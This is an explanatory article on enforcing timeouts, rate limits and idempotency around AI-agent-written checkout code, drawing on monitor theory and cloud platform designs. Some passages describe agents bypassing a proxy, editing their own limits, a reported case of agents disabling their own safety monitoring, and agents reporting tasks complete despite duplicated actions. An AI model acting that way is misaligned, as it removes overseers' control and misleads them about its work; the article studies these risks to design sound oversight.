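Card payments have the same problem. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) studied monitors that check each of an AI agent's actions before it takes effect, assuming that actions cannot be undone. Ray proved that such a monitor cannot enforce the rule "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm". It cannot retract a payment that is never confirmed, and if it blocks payments, it also blocks customers who would have confirmed. An edit automaton could enforce the rule in theory by delaying each payment until the confirmation arrives. At a checkout, this would fail even in theory, because the program waits for the result of the charge before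 it marks the order as paid, so the monitor and the program would wait for each other.

The original edit automata leave out this exchange of results. Reddy (2009), in *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model*, added it by having every action return a result to the program, and showed that monitors which supply results can enforce all safety properties and some other rules. To enforce a one-second timeout, a proxy supplies an error as the call's result after one second and suppresses any answer the provider sends later.

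The proxy cannot make the provider charge a card, but it can make a call return an error, so it can guarantee that the checkout gets an answer or an error within one second. It cannot guarantee that the provider finishes the work, so when the proxy returns an error, the card may or may not have been charged.

This is consistent with the result about requests and deliveries because the assumptions differ. Basin and colleagues assumed that a monitor steps in only when the program attempts something, and that it can then only prevent the event or stop the program. A hanging program attempts nothing. An operating system that can kill a process (a running program) on a timer does not have to wait for the program to act, and it causes the kill itself. It can do this before the deadline, without having to stop the clock.

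*Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2025) defines a monitor as able to act before every clock tick, whether or not the program has done anything. The paper distinguishes events that the monitor can suppress, events that it can cause, and events that it can only observe. The rule "every A is followed by a B within 30 time units" is enforceable if the monitor can cause B. If the program does A at time 0 and then nothing until time 50, the monitor causes B at time 30.

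People have to decide which events a monitor may cause. *Mechanizing Privacy by Design* (Basin, Hublet and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to European privacy law. One of its rules requires a company to delete a user's data within 30 days of a request, and the monitor can carry out the deletion just before the deadline. Another rule allows the company to use personal data only with the user's consent. A monitor that could create consent events could satisfy this rule by recording consent that nobody gave, so the paper's monitor may block the use of data but may never create consent. A timeout needs the same restriction. If a proxy could answer "payment succeeded" on its own, it could meet a one-second limit by sending that answer to every caller, and the shop would ship goods that nobody had paid for.

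Killing a process on a timer gives a guarantee similar to the proxy's. Either the work finishes in time or the process is gone. The kill frees the memory and connections the process held, but it does not stop work the provider has already begun, and cancelling work across several services is a separate practical problem. Killing a process can also do more damage than the proxy. If all 100 of the shop's worker slots belong to one process, killing it because of one hanging purchase could abort 99 others. Both methods depend on a punctual timer. If the machine running the proxy freezes for two seconds, a one-second timeout may take more than two.

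Monitors that insert events are also harder to combine. Schneider's monitors can run side by side because they only stop programs, but Bauer and colleagues point out that one edit automaton may insert events that break another's rule. If a separate component retried failed calls after they passed the shop's rate limiter, the retries could push the total above the provider's cap even though the limiter worked correctly. Placing the limiter after that component would prevent this.

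### Limits that are too tight

A sound monitor can still do a lot of harm by stopping programs that obey the rule. Schneider noted that a monitor enforcing a stricter rule than necessary also enforces the necessary one, and that in the extreme case the stricter rule permits nothing. Bauer and colleagues call enforcement that is sound but not necessarily transparent "conservative", a category that includes a monitor that halts every program.

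Suppose the shop's operators set the proxy's limit at 25 calls a second to stay safely under the provider's cap of 50. The proxy prevents every violation, but 30 purchases arrive each second, so it also turns away five of them, or one in six, that the provider would have accepted. A timeout can fail in the same way. If one call in a hundred takes 0.6 seconds and the operators shorten the timeout from one second to half a second, the shop loses about 26,000 purchases a day (30 per second × 86,400 seconds × 1%). The provider will still charge some of those customers.

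Both settings would pass a test that only checks for violations. Finding the problem requires counting the legitimate operations that the monitor refused. Even transparency is not a full safeguard, because it is relative to the rule as written, and the theory cannot establish that the rule sets the right limit. If the operators had written "at most 25 calls a second" as the rule itself, the proxy would be both sound and transparent, and it would still turn away the same customers.

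A monitor with a trustworthy clock can enforce simple numerical limits exactly. These include the caps, quotas and rate limits in Ray's analysis, which keep a running count for each customer or recipient. A rule such as "never email personal information to a stranger" instead requires a judgment about meaning. If a language model makes that judgment, it will sometimes be wrong, and operators have to balance missed violations against needless refusals.

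Ray measured this trade-off with an AI agent working on tasks that included planted attacks. Without a monitor, attacks succeeded in 45 of 949 runs. With a small language model judging each action, they succeeded in 4, but the monitor blocked 78% of the agent's actions, and the agent's task completion rate fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more lenient judge blocked 12% of actions and left the completion rate almost unchanged at 24.3%, but attacks succeeded in 30 runs, a reduction from 45 that could have been due to chance.

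The experiment also showed that a refusal changes what a program does next. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, the strict judge prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but 5 attacks succeeded only when it was present. Ray's proof about which rules are enforceable doesn't cover such effects, because it assumes that blocking an action has no consequences, such as delays or retries.

At the checkout, those effects could be worse than the refusals. Suppose the proxy's limit is 25 calls a second and the program retries each refused charge until it gets through. Every second, 30 purchases arrive and 25 finish, so the number waiting grows by five, and each waiting purchase holds a worker slot. All 100 slots are busy after about 19 seconds. The shop is then as overloaded as it was when the provider hung, even though the provider is healthy and the proxy has enforced its limit.

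## Where a limit can sit and who can remove it

A monitor can enforce a limit only on the operations that reach it, so its position matters as much as its rule. Suppose the shop asks its coding agent to add refunds to the checkout service. The agent installs the payment provider's client library, which opens its own connections and has no timeout, so the refund calls skip the wrapper, as the fraud check did. When the provider hangs, each refund holds a slot. If customers request about one refund a second, refunds take about 70 seconds to fill the 70 slots that purchases leave free.

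A limit farther from the program might have stopped the refunds. The table lists the places to enforce a limit, from nearest the program to farthest. A language runtime is the software that executes a program's code and connects it to the clock, files and the network. A container is a package in which a program runs with a restricted share of a machine.

| Enforcement point | Information it has | What it can stop | How coarse it is | How code gets past it by accident |
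|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper in the program | the call, its arguments and the order behind it | one call | one kind of call | new code calls the provider directly or through a second HTTP client |
| Framework or library default | every request or call that uses the framework | a malformed request, or a call with no limit of its own | one value for many calls | a caller sets its own value or uses another library |
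| Language runtime | network calls made through its functions, computing time, memory | one call, or all work on one request | one request | code uses a feature that the runtime's check does not cover |
| Operating system or container | processes, memory, computing time, addresses of connections | a process or a connection | everything in the process | a hung call uses almost no memory or computing time, so it stays under the caps |
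| Network proxy or gateway | address, size and timing of each call, and its contents if the proxy can decrypt them | one call, or all calls to an address | one destination or one caller | the network leaves a second route open |
| Service being called | every call that arrives with the shop's key | a call that has arrived | the whole account | code uses another key or another provider |

Neither the wrapper nor a library default stops the refunds, because the provider's client uses neither. A check in the runtime works if the client makes its calls through the runtime's functions. A memory cap on the container doesn't stop the refunds. The proxy ends each refund call after one second, if the client has no other route to the provider. The provider's rate limit covers refunds however the shop sends them, but it doesn't help when the provider itself has hung.

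A limit at an outer point covers more of the program's calls, but less information about each call is available there. For example, only code inside the checkout can easily distinguish a first charge from an accidental second charge for the same order.

### Wrappers that fit together

Ordinary code often has no wrapper. *Composable Building Blocks for Resilient Asynchronous Code* (Tip, 2026) starts from a short JavaScript agent that splits a job into subtasks and sends them all to a language model at once. This works with a few subtasks and a responsive server. With many subtasks, the burst can exceed the model service's rate limit. One hung response stalls the whole batch, and one brief server error discards the results of every successful subtask. If several subtasks send identical requests, each one is billed.

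Each problem has a standard remedy, but JavaScript programmers mostly get them from separate packages whose interfaces don't match. `p-retry` wraps a function, `p-timeout` wraps a call that has already started, and `opossum` provides a circuit breaker object whose `fire` method makes the call. More comprehensive libraries exist for .NET (Polly) and Java (resilience4j).

Tip, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, gives every remedy the same shape. Each one is a function that takes an asynchronous function (one that delivers its result later) and returns another with the same inputs and outputs. The output of one remedy can therefore go straight into the next. In JavaScript, the shop's charge function might get two limits like this:

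```ts
const safeCharge = withTimeout(withRateLimit(charge, 20), 1000);
```

Here `withRateLimit` leaves at least 20 milliseconds between calls, which limits them to 50 a second, and `withTimeout` stops waiting after 1,000 milliseconds. In this order, the time a call spends waiting its turn counts towards the timeout. The published package has nine such functions. The other seven cover retries, fallback answers, caching, recorded responses for tests, two kinds of lock, and a cap on simultaneous calls. Each of the nine has a second version for functions that deliver results piece by piece, as language models do. The package has no circuit breaker yet, though Tip names one as a clear candidate for addition.

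Tip applied the functions to three widely used pieces of software. One was `fetch`, the standard JavaScript function for web requests, which has no timeout, retry, rate limit or cache. It also treats a 429 or 503 response as successful, so a retry wrapper placed directly around `fetch` would not retry after either. Tip's version first turns those responses into errors. Some client libraries accept a replacement for `fetch`, so one wrapped version can cover every request the library makes. The refund client would have been safer if it had this option and the agent had used it.

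The second case was `lowdb`, a small database that keeps its data in a file and has over 22,000 stars on GitHub. If two deposits to one account run at the same time, both can read the old balance, and one then overwrites the other. A lock that admits one operation at a time prevents this. But a transfer holds the lock while it makes a withdrawal and a deposit, which each need the same lock, so with an ordinary lock the transfer would wait for itself forever. Tip's version lets a chain of calls continue if it already holds the lock.

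The third was Strands, a toolkit for building agents on language models, with over 6,800 stars. Its only protection against unreliable services was a retry mechanism, which repeated throttled calls with growing pauses, up to six attempts in total. Despite its popularity, it had no timeout or rate limit at the model layer, the part of the toolkit that calls the language model. The retries would not have helped with a stalled model, because a stalled model sends no throttling error. A client library underneath might still have a timeout.

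Adding the timeout and rate limit to Strands was straightforward, but replacing its retries was harder because Strands sends events to logging and measurement code at the start and end of each model call. When a wrapper handled the retries, three attempts appeared as one unusually slow call. Tip restructured the toolkit so that it sends events for every attempt and lets an application supply its own retry loop. The default loop behaves as before, so an application must opt in to the new protection.

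These cases show that the wrappers work in real software, although Tip did not measure how many failures they prevent. The design makes a limit easier to add but no harder to skip. In the opening example, the programmer hardens the agent by changing one line, from `callLLM` to `robustCallLLM`, and an equally small edit would undo it. The wrapped and unwrapped functions also have the same type by design, so the TypeScript compiler cannot flag a call to the unwrapped one.

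Programmers can reduce this risk by hiding the original function. In the `lowdb` case, Tip's code gives the rest of the program an object with only the locked operations, but any code with access to the database itself can still change a balance directly. Another weakness is that a wrapper's rate limit counts only the calls in its own copy of the program. If the shop ran two copies of the checkout, each could send 50 calls a second, and the provider would receive up to 100.

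### What hosting platforms enforce by default

Companies that host programs set their own limits, which apply even when the author has set none. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, runs a program on its Lambda service for at most 3 seconds per request by default, according to *Configure Lambda Event Function timeout*. The owner can raise this to 30 minutes, although *Lambda quotas* still gives the usual maximum as 15. The same page lists 30 seconds for Lambda Web Functions, a service for programs that run as ordinary web servers. Google's Cloud Run allows 5 minutes by default and up to 60, according to *Configure request timeout for services*.

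Cloudflare's hosting service, Workers, lets a request run for as long as the customer stays connected. The default limit for a paid account is 30 seconds of computing time, which excludes time spent waiting for other services. An average request uses about 2.2 milliseconds of computing time.

The table shows what happens when the provider hangs and the checkout has no timeout of its own, assuming that 30 purchases still arrive each second and the platform adds capacity as needed.

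| Platform | Default time limit for one request | Purchases waiting at once |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Lambda | 3 seconds | 90 |
| AWS Lambda Web Functions | 30 seconds | 900 |
| Google Cloud Run | 5 minutes | 9,000 |
| Cloudflare Workers, paid plan | none while the customer stays connected | grows until customers give up |

If the shop had only its usual 100 slots, Lambda's default would be the only one to prevent an outage, and it would barely do so. On Cloud Run, the slots would fill in 3.3 seconds, long before the 5-minute limit. When that limit is reached, Cloud Run closes the connection and sends the customer an error, but it does not stop the container, which may keep working on the abandoned request and occupying the slot.

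Limits on volume are looser still. A Cloudflare Worker can make 10,000 subrequests, which are calls to other services, for each request it receives. A faulty retry loop could send 10,000 calls for a single purchase, enough to use up 200 seconds of the payment provider's allowance. Cloudflare (2026) suggests setting a lower limit to protect against runaway code and gives an example with 10 subrequests. A Lambda Web Function has an optional rate limit on incoming requests, but AWS leaves it unset. Its lowest setting above zero is 100 requests a second, more than three times the shop's traffic and twice the payment provider's cap.

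Platforms choose these values partly to protect themselves. AWS describes its quotas as guardrails for the customer's account and other customers' workloads, and a checkout that waits 5 minutes for a payment does little harm to either. *Lambda Default Timeout*, an AWS Labs rule for automatic code checkers, treats relying on the 3-second default as an error. A timeout that is too short ends work early, while one that is too long raises costs when code malfunctions and can use up the account's capacity. The rule requires the author to set a timeout but doesn't check whether that author is a person or an AI model.

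### Platforms built for AI-written code

Cloudflare and AWS have both published designs for running AI-generated code that nobody has checked line by line. Cloudflare's *Enterprise AI Vibe Coding Platform* describes a system in which employees build internal tools by prompting. The system treats the generated code as untrusted and puts protection "at the platform level, not the code level".

In this design, two platform programs surround each generated application. The first, the dispatch Worker, receives every request and starts the application with limits on computing time and subrequests. Neither limit covers time spent waiting. The example in Cloudflare's *Custom limits* allows 10 milliseconds and five subrequests. A purchase with a fraud check needs two calls to the provider, so a cap of five subrequests would allow normal work and stop a retry loop almost at once. When an application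 exceeds a limit, the dispatch Worker can catch and log the resulting error.

The second program, the outbound Worker, relays the application's calls to other services. According to Cloudflare's *Outbound Workers*, enabling this Worker also disables the function that opens raw network connections, so outgoing traffic has to use `fetch`, which the Worker intercepts. It would therefore intercept the refund client's calls no matter how the client made them.

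The outbound Worker does not intercept calls from Durable Objects (Cloudflare programs with their own storage) or calls through a feature that identifies the caller by a certificate. An agent could use either for good reasons and bypass monitoring without noticing. Cloudflare's sample outbound Worker also relays each call without a timeout, so the platform's owners would have to add the one-second limit.

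The design keeps passwords and access keys out of the application and has the outbound Worker add them to each call, which makes a second route less useful. If the shop did this with the payment provider's key, the provider would refuse a refund sent by any other route because it would lack a valid key. The agent's first realistic test would then fail, which is much better than a refund feature that works until the provider hangs.

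The AWS design focuses on what the agent may do while it builds software. The agent works inside a MicroVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, files and network. A toolkit gives it instructions for AWS tasks. When the agent calls a tool, such as one that deploys a program, a gateway checks the request against a written policy. In AWS's example, an agent builds an order-processing service and tries to deploy it to production, but the gateway refuses the request. The agent then deploys to a staging environment, which the policy allows, and reports that promotion to production should go through the normal release process.

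The gateway checks only the tool calls that pass through it. AWS therefore recommends blocking other routes in the MicroVM's network settings, since an agent with a command line could otherwise call the deployment service directly. By default, a MicroVM can reach the public internet, according to AWS's *Networking*. The owner picks the network connection at launch, and nobody can switch it while the machine is running.

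### When the author can edit the limit

Lambda will enforce the 30-second timeout in AWS's example on every request, but the agent wrote that number in a configuration file it generated with help from the toolkit. For the checkout, a 30-second timeout would leave 900 purchases waiting at once if the provider hung. That is close to the default quota of 1,000 simultaneous executions, which the shop's other Lambda programs in the same region would also use. An agent trying to fix timeouts could change the 30 to 300 in the same file, and Lambda would enforce the new value.

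A limit can therefore cover every operation and be easy to check, passing two of Anderson's three tests, and still depend entirely on the program's author. On Cloudflare, a project's own configuration file can raise the subrequest limit from 10,000 to 10 million, so an agent that can edit and deploy the project can remove most of the protection. In the design for generated applications, the limit is instead set in the dispatch Worker, which belongs to the platform.

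Cloudflare's Dynamic Workers are programs that another program loads while it runs. One limit can come with the loaded code and another with the call that starts it, and the lower one applies, according to Cloudflare's *Custom resource limits*. If different people control the two limits, each person can lower the effective limit but can't raise it above the one the other has set.

To prevent the agent from removing the limit, the shop would have to give its operators control of the proxy. They would keep the proxy's settings in a repository that the agent can read but not change, and deploy the proxy with credentials that the agent doesn't have. The proxy would remain the only route out of the checkout, and it alone would hold the provider's key. Because the agent can read the settings, it can write a checkout that copes with a one-second limit. It can also propose a new value for the operators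 to approve.

Separate files are not enough if one set of permissions covers them all. Coding agents usually run with their developer's access, as AWS points out, so if the developer can edit the proxy, the agent can too. The same problem can arise when an agent sets up its own MicroVM, as in AWS's example. If its permissions also let it choose the network connection, it can decide whether the single-route rule applies to it. To prevent this, someone else has to choose the connection, or the agent's permissions have to allow only the restricted one.

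OpenAI reported a similar case in October 2026, in which agents carrying out ordinary tasks had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring, according to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

People still have to approve changes to the limit, and they can be careless. If an operator accepts every increase the agent proposes, the formal separation loses most of its value. Even so, a request to change one number in the proxy is much easier to review than the same change buried in 500 lines of new checkout code.

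### What outer limits cost

Separate ownership makes a limit slower to change. If the provider slows down one afternoon and takes 1.2 seconds to answer, the one-second proxy rejects every purchase. A developer who owned the timeout could change it in minutes, but the checkout team has to find an operator. To avoid losing sales, the shop would need someone on call who can change the limit.

The proxy also has little information for deciding when to make exceptions. It might be worth waiting 3 seconds for a large order but not for a small one, and a proxy that receives encrypted calls cannot tell them apart. Operators could let it decrypt the calls or have the checkout label each one. Decryption would expose card details to another program, and labels would again depend on code the agent writes.

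Extra delay is usually a smaller problem. If the proxy added 5 milliseconds to each call, the average number of busy slots on an ordinary day would rise from 6 to 6.15. But if a language model took half a second to judge each payment, the average would rise to about 21.

Every purchase also depends on the proxy, so a proxy fault can stop all sales. The operators must choose in advance whether the system will fail open, which lets calls through when the monitor is broken, or fail closed, which refuses them. Cloudflare offers this choice for Workers on its free plan, which stop running after 100,000 requests in a day. The shop's purchases alone would reach that number in about 56 minutes. If the Worker enforced the shop's cap on purchases per visitor, failing open would remove the cap for the rest of the day, and failing closed would stop all sales. Cloudflare recommends failing closed for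 Workers that are critical to security.

Operators can find many needless refusals before customers do. AWS recommends starting its gateway policies in a log-only mode, which allows every request and records those the policy would have refused. The shop could do the same with its timeout and count the successful payments that took longer than a second. A count from a quiet week may still be too low, because slow responses are more common under load. For Lambda timeouts, AWS recommends testing with data near the largest size the owner expects, since tests often use small samples for convenience.

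The shop can avoid some of these problems by giving the inner and outer limits different values. The wrapper can keep its one-second timeout, which suits a provider that normally answers in 0.2 seconds. The proxy only has to prevent an outage, and 100 slots can handle 30 purchases a second if each takes less than about 3.3 seconds. With a 3-second limit in the proxy, a developer could raise the wrapper's timeout to 2 seconds when the provider is slow, without asking anyone. If the agent then left the wrapper out everywhere, including the refunds, a hung provider would tie up 93 slots and leave 7 free. At 34 purchases a second, though, the same 3-second limit would let every slot fill, so the operators would have to lower it or add slots before a busy season.

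## Timeouts, deadlines and cancellation

The wrapper's one-second limit and the proxy's three-second limit work as intended only if the timeout covers the whole call and giving up frees the worker slot, neither of which happens automatically.

When a checkout makes a timed call to a payment provider, it should start a clock, connect, send the charge and wait. If the clock runs out before the answer arrives, the checkout should stop waiting, close the connection, release the slot and report an error, which the rest of the program has to handle. In practice, the clock often covers only part of the call, and the work often continues after the caller has stopped waiting.

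### What the clock measures

A connection timeout limits how long the caller tries to reach the other machine. A read timeout limits how long the caller waits for the next piece of data. A total timeout limits the time from the first step to the last byte of the response.

Programmers can easily set connection and read timeouts and believe they have limited the total time. In the Python library Requests, `timeout=1.0` allows one second for connecting and another for reading. Requests' *Advanced Usage* warns that neither measures real elapsed time. The connection timeout also restarts for each of the provider's network addresses. If the provider has two addresses and the first is dead, a purchase can wait one second for the dead address and another for a response from the working one. At 30 purchases a second, those two-second waits take up 60 slots instead of 30.

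A read timeout restarts whenever data arrives, so a slow trickle can keep a call alive indefinitely. A comment in the source code of urllib3, the library Requests is built on, gives an example (reproduced on Furo's documentation site). A server that sends one byte every 15 seconds never triggers a 20-second timeout, even though the request takes several minutes. If the payment provider sent one byte every 0.9 seconds, a 600-byte answer would take nine minutes without triggering a one-second read timeout, and the shop's slots would fill in 3.3 seconds.

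This is rare between ordinary servers. According to the Requests documentation, the read timeout measures the wait for the first byte in 99.9% of cases. But language models normally send their answers in pieces. If the checkout used a model to screen each order, a read timeout would not stop the request from holding its slot for as long as the model kept sending text.

Pydantic's *Timeouts* describes HTTPX, a Python library with a default limit of five seconds. That limit also measures inactivity. A separate timeout, which is easy to overlook, limits the wait for one of the program's open connections to become free. The default is much better than none, but it would not save the shop, because 30 purchases a second, each held for five seconds, need 150 slots.

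Programmers often have to turn on total timeouts themselves. In OkHttp, a client library for Java and Kotlin, *callTimeout* covers looking up the address, connecting, sending, the server's work and reading the answer, including any retries. It is off by default, as is AWS's *callTimeout*, which also includes retries. The similar setting in *Class Timeout.Builder*, from another Java client, covers a complete call "not including retries", so a program that makes three attempts could wait three times the configured limit.

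A timeout can also cover more work than expected. The article in the Amazon Builders' Library describes a service whose timeout of about 20 milliseconds worked well except just after a new version went live. New servers had no connections to reuse, and the timeout included setting up a secure connection, which took longer than 20 milliseconds. The team first raised the timeout, then changed the program to open its connections before it received any traffic.

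### How retries and nesting change the slot count

The calculations so far have all used one formula, which queueing theorists call Little's law:

slots in use = arrival rate × time each purchase holds its slot

A small share of stuck calls can take down a whole service, as the shop's unwrapped fraud check did. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of the company's book on running large services, describes a system with 1,000 worker threads that receives 1,000 requests a second. Each request normally takes 0.1 seconds, so 100 threads are busy. If 5% of requests never finish and each holds its thread until a 100-second time limit, those 50 requests a second need 5,000 threads. The system has only 1,000, so 80.4% of all requests fail. Google adds that average response times can hide the cause.

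Retries multiply the time each purchase holds its slot. Suppose the checkout tries a charge up to three times and allows one second for each attempt. When the provider hangs, each purchase holds its slot for three seconds, so the shop needs 90 slots. Programmers usually add a pause between attempts to reduce the load on a struggling service. Two pauses of 0.2 seconds bring the total to 102 slots, more than the shop has.

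The order of the wrappers decides whether the second is a limit on each attempt or on the purchase:

```python
retry(timeout(charge, 1.0), attempts=3)   # up to 3 seconds
timeout(retry(charge, attempts=3), 1.0)   # up to 1 second
```

The second line brings the shop back to 30 slots. With it, a first attempt that hangs uses up the whole second, so the retry helps only after a quick failure such as a refused connection. A shorter timeout for each attempt inside the longer one, such as 0.3 seconds, leaves time for three tries but cuts off more answers that were only slow.

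| Arrangement | Longest time a purchase holds its slot | Slots needed when the provider hangs |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, one second in total | 1 second | 30 |
| One second to connect and one to read, first of two addresses dead | 2 seconds | 60 |
| Three attempts of one second each | 3 seconds | 90 |
| The same, with two pauses of 0.2 seconds | 3.4 seconds | 102 |
| Three attempts, one second around all of them | 1 second | 30 |
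| Three attempts with no wrapper, proxy ends each after 3 seconds | 9 seconds | 270 |

The last row shows a weakness in the proxy's three-second limit. The proxy receives each attempt as a separate call, with no information linking it to the other attempts at the same purchase. To limit the time for the whole purchase, operators need an enforcement point that handles all of it, such as a hosting platform's request timeout.

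### Passing on the time that is left

A purchase can hit several timeouts by making several calls, as well as by retrying one. One purchase in ten needs a fraud check and so makes two calls to the provider. If each call gets three one-second attempts, and the checkout goes on to the charge after a failed check, those purchases hold their slots for six seconds. The total is 27 × 3 + 3 × 6 = 99 slots, even though every timeout works.

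A deadline avoids this by fixing the moment when the whole task must end. Each operation gets whatever time remains. In deadline propagation, each service passes the remaining time to the services it calls. In Google's example, a server gives a request 30 seconds and spends 7 before calling a second server, which gets 23. The second server spends 4 and gives a third server 19.

gRPC, an open-source framework for calls between services, has this built in. In the example in gRPC's *Deadlines*, a client sends a request at 13:00:00 and wants an answer within two seconds. The first server works for half a second and then calls a billing server with a limit of 1.5 seconds. gRPC sends the time left rather than the clock time of the deadline because two machines' clocks may disagree. If the billing server's clock ran one second fast, a deadline of 13:00:02 would leave it only half a second.

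The Java and Go versions pass the deadline on by default, but in C++ the programmer has to enable this. No version sets a deadline unless the client asks for one, so if the first client doesn't, there is no deadline to pass on.

Without deadline propagation, an inner service can keep working after its caller has timed out. Suppose the shop moves its payment code into a separate service, also with 100 slots. The checkout waits one second for that service, but the agent has given the service's call to the provider a fixed 20-second timeout. When the provider hangs, the checkout uses 30 slots and looks healthy, while the payment service needs 30 × 20 = 600 slots and fills up in 3.3 seconds. After the provider recovers, any calls it lost can still hold payment slots for up to 20 seconds, even though the customers have already received an error. With propagation, the payment service would never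 wait longer than the checkout, so 30 slots would be enough.

Google recommends that a service check the time left before each stage of its work, since a request may have expired while it sat in a queue. It also recommends that the service pass on slightly less time than it has, perhaps by a few hundred milliseconds, to allow for the network and its own final steps. A few hundred milliseconds would be a large share of a one-second purchase, so the shop would have to measure how much it needs.

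### Why giving up does not stop the work

A timeout ends the caller's wait, but whether the work also stops depends on the program doing it. When a gRPC deadline passes, the server's library marks the call as cancelled, but according to gRPC's *Cancellation* it generally cannot interrupt the handler, the function doing the work. In this approach, called cooperative cancellation, the handler has to check from time to time whether its call has been cancelled, and stop itself. In Java, Go and C++, the library also cancels any calls the handler has made to other services. In some other languages, the handler's author has to write code to do that.

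According to gRPC's Python documentation, a server has a fixed pool of threads and cancelling a call does not end its thread, so a handler that never checks for cancellation keeps its thread. If the shop's payment service were such a server and its handler waited for the provider with no time limit, the library would mark 30 calls a second as cancelled while all 100 threads became occupied.

Experienced programmers also make mistakes with cancellation. *Cancellation in Systems* (Sethi, Pan et al.) examined 156 cancellation bugs and 62 cancellation feature requests in 13 widely used systems written in Java, C# and Go. A coding agent can easily make the same kind of mistake, because a loop without a cancellation check behaves correctly in every test that lets it finish.

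gRPC's blog suggests that a server may do better to finish a request after its deadline if the answer takes a lot of computation and can be stored and reused.

### Stopping a program by force

Code that never checks for cancellation needs a monitor that can stop it from outside. The operating system can kill a process at any point, and a language runtime can stop a smaller unit. One such runtime, Wasmtime, runs programs in WebAssembly, a compact format that many platforms use for untrusted code. Its *Interrupting Wasm Execution* describes two ways to interrupt these programs.

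Wasmtime can interrupt a running WebAssembly program using either fuel or epochs. With fuel, the host (the program that runs the WebAssembly code) provides a fixed amount, the code uses it up as it executes instructions, and Wasmtime interrupts the code when none is left. The same program with the same fuel normally stops at the same instruction every time, which makes a failure easy to reproduce. With epochs, the host raises a counter at intervals, such as once a second, and Wasmtime interrupts a program when the counter reaches that program's limit. Epochs slow programs by about 10%, less than fuel does, but the stopping point varies from run to run. With either method, the host can end the program permanently or pause it and decide later whether it should continue.

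Both methods work well against runaway loops, but they don't replace a timeout on network calls, because a program waiting for a response runs no code to interrupt. The host has to set a time limit on the calls it makes on the program's behalf.

Forced stopping works even on code that was not written to handle it, but it is dangerous because a killed process runs none of its clean-up code, whereas a cooperative handler can release a reserved item or undo a half-finished change before it exits. On an ordinary day about six purchases are waiting for the provider at any moment, so killing the checkout process leaves about six charges that may go through with no program left to mark the orders as paid. Items the checkout had reserved stay reserved, and a file it was writing may be left incomplete. Operators therefore usually ask a process to stop, give it some seconds to finish, and kill it only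 if it is still running.

The checkout can also prepare for being killed by saving a record of each charge before sending it. After a restart, the shop has a list of payments whose outcome it needs to check.

### Charging a card only once

Retrying a payment that timed out can charge the customer twice, because the first attempt may have succeeded. Leach's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, on Stripe's blog, lists three possibilities: the caller never reached the provider, the provider failed partway through, or the provider finished and the reply was lost. Retrying is safe if the caller never connected, but after a timeout the caller usually cannot tell which of the three happened.

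The remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the caller attaches to an operation and repeats with every retry. The provider carries out the operation at most once per key. It processes the charge normally if the key is new and returns the stored result if the charge has already finished.

```python
def checkout(order):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            provider.charge(order.card, order.total,
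                            key=order.payment_key, timeout=0.3)
            order.mark_paid()
            return
        except TimeoutError:
            pass
    order.mark_unknown()
```

The shop creates `payment_key` once and saves it with the order before the first attempt. If the loop generated a new key on each pass, the code would look almost the same and could charge the customer three times.

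The provider sets the conditions on a key. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* says that the company stores the first result for each key, including a 500 error (an internal server failure), and returns it for every repeat, so retrying with the same key never turns a stored error into a success. Stripe also rejects a reused key if the details of the request have changed, so a customer who enters a different card needs a new key. Stripe may delete keys that are at least 24 hours old, and reusing a deleted key creates a new charge. If the shop retried Friday's unresolved payments on Monday, it could charge those customers again even with the correct keys.

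Reviewing the checkout code would not catch that mistake, because the 24 hours appear nowhere in it. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) describes payment systems in which every file passes review but the files together can still charge a customer twice. It proposes that programmers declare the provider's key lifetime next to the key, and that a checker report a missing declaration as a fault.

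Asking the provider whether a charge went through, and retrying only if it did not, cannot always work, as Li (2026) proved in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*. Suppose a charge times out, and the checkout queries the provider for a minute, finds nothing and sends another charge. If the first request was lost, the retry is correct. If it was only delayed and arrives after 90 seconds, the queries return the same result and the customer pays twice. Any fixed waiting time has this problem, because the request could be delayed for longer. Waiting is safe only if the provider states how long a request can stay in transit, and few do.

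Li also measured how often AI agents duplicate actions when they act directly, using 25,930 simulated episodes of tasks such as billing customers and sending email. When only the reply was lost, the strongest models checked before retrying, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes. When the original request was still on its way, the same models duplicated it in 56%. Offering an idempotency key on every operation that changes something cut the overall rate of duplicates from 28% to 4%. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

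The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key on a retry. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether models would reuse a valid key when given clear rules and one extra, invalid key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid one a "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when it was called an "Alternative key string". Two larger models of the same generation, Sol and Terra, were right every time. The test covered only four software tasks, so it does not show how often agents confuse keys in practice, but it is a good reason to have ordinary code handle the key.

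*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the idempotency key from the action itself, combining the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time period. The time period can cause two problems for a shop. With one-minute periods, a retry one second after the first attempt falls into the next minute about once in 60 times and gets a new key. Two genuine purchases of the same item by one customer within the same minute could also share a key if nothing else distinguished them. A key saved with the order avoids both problems.

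The shop's proxy could enforce part of this by refusing any charge that arrives without a key, if it can read the calls. It cannot distinguish a new key for a new purchase from one created by a careless retry, because only the checkout has that information. For orders whose outcome remains unknown, *API idempotency*, from Adyen, another payment company, recommends using the provider's webhooks to trace responses lost to timeouts.

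### Choosing the number

The Amazon Builders' Library bases a timeout on the share of good calls that a team is willing to cut off by mistake. If that share is 0.1%, the team sets the timeout at the 99.9th percentile of the called service's measured response times, the time within which 99.9% of answers arrive.

Suppose the shop measures its provider and gets the times in the table below. The shop handles about 2.6 million purchases a day.

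| Timeout | Good calls that finish in time | Good calls cut off per day | Slots needed when the provider hangs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 seconds | 99% | about 26,000 | 18 |
| 1 second | 99.9% | about 2,600 | 30 |
| 2.5 seconds | 99.99% | about 260 | 75 |
| 4 seconds | 99.999% | about 26 | 120 |

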